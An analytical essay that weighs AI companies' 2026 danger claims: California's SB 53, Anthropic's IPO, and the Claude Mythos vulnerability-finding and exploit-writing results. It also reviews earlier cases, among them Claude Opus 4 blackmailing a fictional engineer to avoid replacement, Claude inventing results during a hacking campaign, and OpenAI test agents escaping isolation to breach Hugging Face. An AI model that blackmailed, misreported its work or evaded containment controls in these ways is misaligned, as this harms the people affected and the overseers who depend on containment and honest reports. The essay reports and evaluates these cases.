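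The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, which limits the ban. The potential harm must reach a minimum amount, and the risk must arise in one of the ways listed in Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

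Legislators weakened the ban before passing it by adding the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Only the state attorney general can bring a case. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, so the highest fine for one violation would be about 0.001% of that. The fine is unlikely to deter a company of that size, though a public finding that it had misled people about a catastrophe might.

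A ban on false statements might also encourage companies to say nothing. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong forum post, discussed this possibility. One replied that the ban would do more good than harm if the law also required companies to discuss catastrophic risk in enough detail. SB 53's reporting duties prevent large developers from avoiding the subject altogether, though they can still withhold opinions they aren't required to give.

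### What the money shows

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses Anthropic of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release", and points out that its valuation rose sharply after it warned about Mythos. The valuation did rise after the warning, but revenue was also growing very quickly. Martin Cid Magazine's *Anthropic files to go public* reports that the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.8 billion in the first, with much of the growth coming from businesses and developers who used Claude's programming tools. Investors would probably have paid more for a company with that growth even if it had never warned anyone. A private company also gets a new valuation only when it raises money, so nobody can compare its price the day before a warning with its price the day after.

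Anthropic's public offering is better evidence of whether warnings scare investors off. In September, Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. In October, investors received 93 pages of risk factors. Yet Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had planned. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. The warnings did not prevent a successful sale, but the price might have been higher, lower or the same without them.

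Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). By 24 November they had fallen below $76, which was under the offer price, and Inquisitr reported that the reasons were not immediately clear (*Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*, 2026). Anthropic's warnings were still in print when the shares fell by a third from their peak, so crediting the warnings for the first day's rise leaves the later fall unexplained.

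Other factors also affect Anthropic's share price. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes the shares as a widely used proxy for AI investment in general, so they move with investors' view of the whole sector. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a wider mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. Such a discount would result from the company's legal commitments, rather than from anything its executives say about danger.

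None of these figures isolates the effect of a warning. An event study could come closer. Researchers would choose warnings that surprised the market, measure how the company's shares moved over the next day or two, and subtract the movement of similar companies' shares. If Larkfield fell 3% while comparable firms fell 5%, the warning might have added two percentage points to Larkfield's return. This would be difficult with Anthropic, because its shares began trading only in November 2026 and can move 13% in a day for no clear reason. A warning about AI as a whole could also move the other companies' shares, which would distort the comparison.

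Experiments avoid some of these problems by showing a warning to randomly chosen people, as Hoes and Gilardi did with stories about existential risk. But they measured worry, not willingness to pay. To test the publicity view, researchers would need to show one group of business customers or investors a danger claim, show another group the same capability described without alarm, and ask both what they would pay. They could also ask how much each group trusted the company. Opinion polls can track fear and trust over time, but they have the same weakness as share prices, because the public also reacts to incidents, job losses and new products.

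### What governments did

If companies warned in order to get favourable federal rules, they had gained little by September 2026. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China and rejected the need for new AI regulation, the AP reported. His administration evaluates some companies' models through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the Biden administration created that body in 2023. In California, SB 53 was a reduced version of SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

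Anthropic told investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies list many possible risks for investors, so the sentence alone would prove little, but Trump's response and David Sacks's attacks make the risk more believable.

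The clearest loss came from Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or stay away, however the courts ruled.

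Anthropic's refusal was a costly signal that it cared about those limits, because a company that did not care could have kept the government as a customer. But the dispute was about how the military could use the models, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's claims about the models' dangerous abilities are accurate.

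## Checking the claims about Claude Mythos Preview

A model's abilities are usually easier to check than its maker's reasons for talking about them. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, has an unusually full public record. Anthropic gave specific figures, a British government institute tested the model, programmers who maintain widely used software judged the model's reports, and a competitor tried to get the same results from much cheaper models.

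### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presented the model as proof that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic wrote that Mythos had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". Further down, it wrote of thousands of previously unknown flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser", along with other software. The first sentence would be true if each operating system and browser had one such flaw, but the second sounds like thousands in each. Much of the press repeated the second version.

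*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic searched for security flaws. Each copy of the model received a program's source code in a sealed environment, with an instruction that amounted to "please find a security vulnerability". The copies worked on different files, starting with those that Claude had rated most likely to contain interesting bugs, and ran the program to test their suspicions. Another copy then judged whether each report was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. They revealed a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and produced several dozen other findings.

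The largest improvement was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, the model produced 181 working exploits. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

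One of the showcased flaws was less serious than it sounded. The announcement stressed that automated tools had run a faulty line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, five million times without detecting it. Carlini and colleagues add that the flaw is not critical and would be hard to exploit.

Anthropic withheld the model from general release, along with the details of most flaws, because the software's owners had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. For some of the undisclosed flaws, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code to check that the text hasn't changed. A hash can't show that the flaw is real, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the secrecy made some claims hard to verify.

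Eleven other organisations joined Project Glasswing at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others got access so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also announced what participants would pay afterwards, so the restricted programme could eventually bring in revenue.

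### Selected successes

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate. According to AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf thought withholding the model helped the company's image and kept experts from validating its claims. Another expert in the same article found the claims "substantial".

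In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel of spectacular successes". If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them. Schneier and Lie also suspected that Mythos would do worse on software unlike its training data, such as the code in medical devices, and that a group of large technology firms was not well suited to finding out. They still considered the decision to hold the model back evidence of seriousness.

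flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that the 244-page system card, which was meant to record the model's tests, contains no count of unknown flaws and no false-positive rate. The figure that drew the most attention, "thousands" of unknown flaws, appeared in Anthropic's blog posts.

Anthropic had partly answered the objection about false alarms. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm by detecting the faulty access, and they had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg. For flaws in general, they said contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticised Anthropic for basing a claim about thousands of flaws on so few reviews.

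The 198 reports that the contractors reviewed may differ from the rest, because Anthropic sent the most severe bugs to human reviewers first. This is a bigger problem than the number of reviews. If Anthropic had chosen the 198 reports at random, the agreement rate for all reports would probably lie between 84% and 93%.

In mid-April the security company VulnCheck searched the public CVE database, which gives each known software flaw a number. It found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that mentioned Glasswing. These counts were far below the "thousands" claimed, but it was too early to judge the claim because Anthropic's disclosure rules allow it to keep a flaw secret for up to 135 days after reporting it.

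### Ten attacks on an undefended network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of test, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished.

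Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were only 7%, a model would still succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts. If the true rate were 65%, three or fewer successes would be about as rare. Statisticians conventionally treat every rate between those limits as compatible with the result. So AISI's test shows that Mythos could take over this network, but its success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one attempt in 15 to two in three.

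Luck could also explain some of the difference between Mythos and Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good, Mythos would still get all three successes about one time in ten. The average number of steps is better evidence of improvement because every attempt contributes to it.

Even a low success rate would matter to an attacker who can keep trying. At 7%, thirty attempts would have an almost 90% chance of producing at least one success. This assumes nobody notices the failures, and AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

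AISI later tested the newer version that Glasswing partners were using. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this version took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a simulated industrial control system, where the earlier version had failed. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between 26% and 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier range.

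### Five flaws in curl become one

Curl, a program for transferring data, runs on more than twenty billion phones, cars and other devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), says he accepted an offer to try the model but never got access, so someone else scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code with Mythos and sent him the report in May.

The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg's team examined them for several hours and decided that three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The fourth was an ordinary bug, and the fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty bugs that were not security flaws, and barely any of these were false alarms.

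Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos "was primarily marketing" and that the model had found nothing more advanced than other tools had. But he also wrote that all modern models were good at finding flaws, and that any project that had not yet used them would probably find a huge number.

This case includes the baseline that Khlaaf had asked for. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. But Mythos examined the code after the easier bugs had been fixed, so even a much better tool would have found fewer. The result is evidence against the idea that Mythos can find serious flaws anywhere, but weaker evidence of how it would have compared with the other tools on the code before those fixes.

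The Firefox result was very different. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that one release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos. Anthropic says this was more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for an earlier release. Holley also advised other teams to bring "relentless and single-minded focus" to the work, so effort may explain part of the increase. A fair comparison would give two models the same code and budget, which neither the curl nor the Firefox case did.

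### Cheaper models and the same flaws

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding software flaws, tried to reproduce Anthropic's best-known examples. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving eight small, cheap models the function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos had found this flaw and written an exploit that gave complete control of a machine. All eight models spotted the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder; only one of the small models worked out the whole problem, and another's answer was that the code was robust.

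Many sceptics, including Schneier, cited this result. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that AISLE had told the models which code to examine and given them detailed hints. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to looking for a needle beside a single straw, while Mythos had to search a haystack.

The models also often flagged safe code as flawed. After a reader raised the point, AISLE tested six of them on the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, running each model three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired version. At those rates, if 10 of a program's 1,000 functions had a flaw, the models would flag all 10 and about 660 harmless ones.

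AISLE responded with a better experiment. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that the company built a simple scanner that gave small models whole files and made them review their own findings. On the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, the models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm about the repaired version in only 1 of 18. AISLE then scanned about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. The scanner produced hundreds of candidates, and people using coding assistants reviewed the top 30 to 40. Several were real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still undecided. The experiments cost less than $100 in total.

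The follow-up answers much of the complaint about the haystack, although AISLE already knew about the famous flaw when it tested the scanner on the file containing it. AISLE also admits that this scanner would probably miss many of the harder flaws that its full product had found. It has since counted public credits: three each for itself and Anthropic in one FreeBSD release cycle, and five for itself and one for Anthropic in an OpenSSL release. These counts depend partly on how much effort each company put into a project, and AISLE chose which projects to compare.

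AISLE's experiments show that finding serious old flaws does not require Mythos. They show much less about exploits. The small models proposed ways to attack the FreeBSD flaw, but none of these used Mythos's method of splitting the attack across several messages, and AISLE did not test them.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one score and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

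Epoch AI also said that some people had thought the two models were equal because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, or had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

Some of the scores came from Anthropic or from companies it had given access to. Epoch AI says four tests contributed much of the jump, and Anthropic ran Mythos on three of them.

| Test | Where the Mythos score came from | Among the four main contributors? |
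|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated networks | AISI | Yes |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic ran the model; the benchmark's creators verified the results | Yes |
| ExploitGym | Anthropic ran the model on an academic benchmark | Yes |
| SCONE-bench | Anthropic ran the model on a benchmark it had helped develop | Yes |
| AISI's hidden-text tasks | AISI | No |
| CyScenarioBench | Anthropic's launch post for a later model; the company Irregular designed the test | No |
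| XBOW's web test | XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos | No |
| CTI-REALM | A published chart; Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, designed the test | No |
| CyberGym and Cybench | Public leaderboards | No |

Anthropic's involvement does not make the scores wrong. According to the company's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a program scores each exploit in ExploitBench, and the benchmark's academic creators checked the transcripts. Mythos gained full control using 21 of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, and no other model did so even once with the standard set-up. On ExploitGym, with security defences switched off, Mythos succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15.

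AISI found a similar jump without relying on Anthropic's trials. According to The Decoder, it estimated in February 2026 that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. So the improvement in exploit writing is well supported, although the exact figure of seven months depends heavily on Anthropic's own tests.

The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives launch scores on CyberGym of 83.1% for Mythos and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI used 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in a later Anthropic system card. That would cut the gap from 16.5 percentage points to about nine.

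Cost can also change the ranking. XBOW found that Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. But The Decoder reports that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

Epoch AI was much less certain that Mythos was better at finding flaws. New high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also given companies a lot of free usage, so they may have found more flaws mainly because they searched more. Epoch AI thought Mythos's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

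### What the counts of flaws mean

On 22 May, an initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws across more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos rated 6,202 of these flaws high or critical, and the table tracks that group.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
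| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Found to be real and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| High- or critical-severity flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate from those checks to all 6,202 reports and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection is sound if the firms checked a random selection of reports. If they received the clearest or most alarming ones first, a larger share of the unchecked reports will be wrong, and checking more reports chosen the same way would not fix this.

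A more cautious calculation starts from the 1,094 confirmed flaws. To reach 2,000, the lowest number that could be called "thousands", only 906 of the 4,450 unchecked reports, or about one in five, would have to be serious. Anthropic's claim is therefore probably true even if the unchecked reports are much less reliable than the checked ones. The 23,019 total is far less certain, because Mythos rated most of those flaws medium or low, and the 62.4% figure does not apply to them.

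The update also weakens a figure from April, when contractors agreed exactly with 89% of the model's severity ratings. By May, reviewers had downgraded nearly a third of the real flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. Maintainers downgraded even more. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of the findings rated by both as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers know their own code best, though they may prefer a milder rating. The downgrades cast doubt on Epoch AI's suggestion that Mythos is good at judging severity.

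By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidates, including some found by other Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. The valid findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

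Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without an independent check. Reports to curl suggest that the 94.2% may not apply to such findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined 34 reports to curl from a scanning service that Anthropic had launched in October. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed nine. Only 24% of the 25 assessed reports were confirmed. Curl is unusually well tested, so other projects may confirm a larger share.

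Critics emphasized the low number of repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that VulnCheck counted 217 from Anthropic's list of individual findings. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 flaws patched. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and concluded that VulnCheck's criticism is partly correct and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

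Anthropic marked 1,654 findings as duplicates, a label it uses when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. VulnCheck misread the label as a sign that other people had found the flaws first. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the individual findings listed, so the 37,966 candidates may represent far fewer separate flaws.

Comparing repairs with candidate flaws is also misleading, because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 repairs among 1,596 reported flaws in May, or 6%. By November the share was 12%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. The low share therefore shows that maintainers could not keep up, and we can infer little from it about whether the flaws were real.

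VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws publicly credited to Anthropic, and argued that this undermined the warnings of danger. But Anthropic reported these flaws privately so that owners could fix them before attackers learned of them. If the programme worked, few of the flaws would ever be used in an attack.

The largest totals are the hardest to check. In May, Anthropic said its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. By October, the total verified through Glasswing had reached at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Cornelißen points out that outsiders cannot see the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

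This secrecy makes the critics' claims hard to check too. In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Schneier also complained that Anthropic would not release the details. One reader replied that, without those details, Schneier could not know the claim was false.

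### The release in June

Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to offer models like Mythos widely once safeguards could block their most dangerous uses. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5, which its system card described as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks.

Sceptics thought Anthropic had been exaggerating, because it released such a model two months after calling its predecessor too dangerous. Gary Marcus's phrase "scare, hype, release" sums up this view. Anthropic said the restriction had always been temporary and depended on safeguards. Releasing the model with safeguards does not contradict the warning, because a model that refuses to write exploits for strangers is much less dangerous than the same model without that restraint.

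The timing makes those safeguards especially important. By late May, owners had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them, so Anthropic could hardly argue that defenders had finished their work. To be adequate by June, its safeguards must either have improved enough in eighteen days or have been nearly ready when Anthropic said that nobody's were adequate. Outsiders would need to test both the May and June versions to find out which was true.

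Epoch AI, writing two days after the release, did not think the cyber abilities were "just hype". It discussed what would happen if they became widely available, so it evidently did not think they already were. If they were, owners would have to patch flaws much faster. One reason is that a patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic tested this with 18 recent Firefox patches, from which Mythos Preview built eight working exploits.

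Anthropic separately widened access for defenders. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined Glasswing, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In October, Anthropic let security professionals apply to use models with fewer blocking filters. This is consistent with the filters being meant to stop misuse, although selling a less restricted product to vetted customers also makes commercial sense.

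### A verdict on each claim

In the table below, "confirmed" means that evidence from outside Anthropic supports the claim. "Unconfirmed" means that the claim may be true but public evidence cannot settle it, and "overstated" means that the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The last two rows rate sceptics' claims by the same standard.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview found flaws that people had missed for decades | Confirmed | Maintainers repaired flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD, and the details are public |
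| It was much better than earlier models at writing exploits | Confirmed | AISI's tests and academic benchmarks agree, though the size of the jump depends largely on trials that Anthropic ran |
| It found thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws | Unconfirmed, but probably true | Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 in open-source software by May; outsiders cannot check the partners' totals |
| It found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser | Unconfirmed | The public examples cover only some of them, and owners of closed systems can repair flaws quietly |
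| It was a leap forward in finding flaws | Unconfirmed | A surge in searching could explain the surge in findings, and curl's maintainers saw no leap |
| It surpassed all but the most skilled humans | Unconfirmed | None of these tests compared it directly with human experts on the same tasks |
| Experts nearly always agree with its severity ratings | Overstated | Reviewers later downgraded nearly a third of the real flaws it had rated high or critical, and maintainers downgraded more |
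| It was too dangerous for general release in April | Unconfirmed | AISI confirmed the threat only to small, weakly defended networks, and nobody can observe what attackers would have done with it |
| Small, cheap models can do the same | Overstated | They found some of the same flaws, but AISLE did not show that they could write the exploits |
| Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws | Unconfirmed | Nobody has published a comparison on the same code with the same budget |

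## How other danger claims have held up

Few danger claims are as well documented as Anthropic's claims about Mythos. The evidence about five others, made between 2019 and 2026, ranges from a model that anyone could download to a report in which outsiders could check almost nothing. For each case, this section covers the claim, the evidence that came with it, who could check it, what they found, and how the press reported it.

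### GPT-2 and the fear of fake news

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of text in fluent paragraphs. The company released a small version and withheld the largest because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). It worried about fake news, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. In its announcement, OpenAI both claimed that the model wrote convincing text and predicted that people would misuse it.

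MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI changed its policy to a "staged release", in which it published larger and larger versions over several months. By November, OpenAI was calling the staged release its "original" plan.

In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used about $50,000 worth of computing to train a model the same size as OpenAI's full model, and put it online. This left OpenAI with much less reason to wait. That month, OpenAI still planned to hold the full model back for a few months, and said that a partner's findings or misuse of the half-size version could change the plan.

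OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. It acknowledged that others had published larger models since August, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size version, which was already public, scored 6.72, so releasing the full model probably added little risk.

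The capability claim was right, but the forecast did not come true in the first nine months. The Brown copy had been available for more than two months by then, which weakens the argument that OpenAI's caution prevented the harm, although prevented harm is hard to distinguish from harm that was never coming. OpenAI's later experience suggests that the problem was real but came later and took more forms than the company had predicted. In 2022 it wrote that people had tried to misuse GPT-3, the next model, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products.

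Later press coverage overstated OpenAI's warning. OpenAI had raised a concern about misuse, but The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) described the model itself as dangerous.

### A blackmailer in an invented office

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails revealed that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the new system shared its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting replacement.

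A follow-up study in June put sixteen models from several developers in a similar position, this time with a fictional executive as the target. Models from OpenAI and Google often resorted to blackmail too. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the model's assigned goal, the models almost never resorted to blackmail. Anthropic published the code, so anyone with access to the models could repeat the experiment or change the scenario.

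There is therefore good evidence for the narrow claim that these models did this in this scenario. The 84% rate is a very poor guide to ordinary use, because it applies only after someone has arranged the threat, the secret and the lack of alternatives. If one office in a million had the same combination, the rate across all offices would be below one in a million. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour outside tests.

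It is also unclear whether the models treated the scenario as real. In the June study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. That seems to count against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious fiction. But this evidence relies on the model's own statements about what it believed, and after the break-ins of 2026 Anthropic admitted that it had trusted such statements too much.

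News coverage left out much of this. *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025), a story by the news agency AFP that Fortune carried, opened with models "exhibiting troubling new behaviors" and reported that Claude "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". The rest of Fortune's headline mentioned stress-testing, but Urbain did not explain until the tenth paragraph that such behaviour appeared only when researchers tested models with extreme scenarios, and never mentioned that the engineer and the affair were invented. Urbain also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, as insisting that "we're not making anything up". Hobbhahn was defending the finding that models deceive, which is compatible with the office setting being fictional.

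### An espionage campaign without named victims

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

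This was an incident claim, but Anthropic's report included no logs, victims' names or indicators of compromise (traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder). Security researchers complained that they had nothing to work with. A day later, Anthropic also corrected its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate that could be several hundred times lower.

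Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. According to Anthropic, the hackers relied mostly on common, freely available tools, which leave less distinctive traces than custom-made ones. The report also included details that a pure advertisement would have left out, such as that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

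The BBC and the Guardian both used the word "claims" in their headlines, which was appropriate for a story with a single source. US Senator Chris Murphy was less cautious and cited the report as proof that regulation was urgent. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered him: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun accused those people of using dubious studies to regulate open models out of existence.

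LeCun questioned motives but gave no evidence that the attacks had not happened. The case is also an odd argument against open models, because the hackers used a closed one. A supporter of restrictions could answer that Anthropic noticed the hackers and banned their accounts, which the developer of an open model could not have done. LeCun also had a stake, since Meta was the best-known American company releasing open models.

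Anthropic said it had notified the victims and worked with the authorities, so there are people who could confirm or contradict its account. Outsiders don't know who most of them are, and the public has only Anthropic's word for the attribution to China. Many sceptics had doubted that a model could carry out most of a break-in, but within a year, in 2026, several models had done so in tests and at least one had done so outside them. This makes that part of Anthropic's account easier to believe, but it doesn't establish what happened in September 2025 or how much of it the humans did.

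### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the next case, the victim reported the attack before the AI company did. On 16 July 2026, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into some of its systems and said it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from one of its own tests.

Hugging Face had its own records of the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's technical report covers OpenAI's side of the incident and describes how, during an internal hacking evaluation, models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

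Hugging Face published its account before it knew who was responsible, so it could not have tailored the account to match OpenAI's. A company could exaggerate its model's abilities in its own report, but it could not put matching events in someone else's logs. The basic facts of this case are the best supported of the five, and METR's separate investigation of how the agents behaved adds to the evidence.

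The logs at Hugging Face can't show why the models acted as they did, or whether anyone could have predicted it. Outsiders depend largely on OpenAI for that information, and the company has been fairly frank. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete the evaluation, not to harm Hugging Face.

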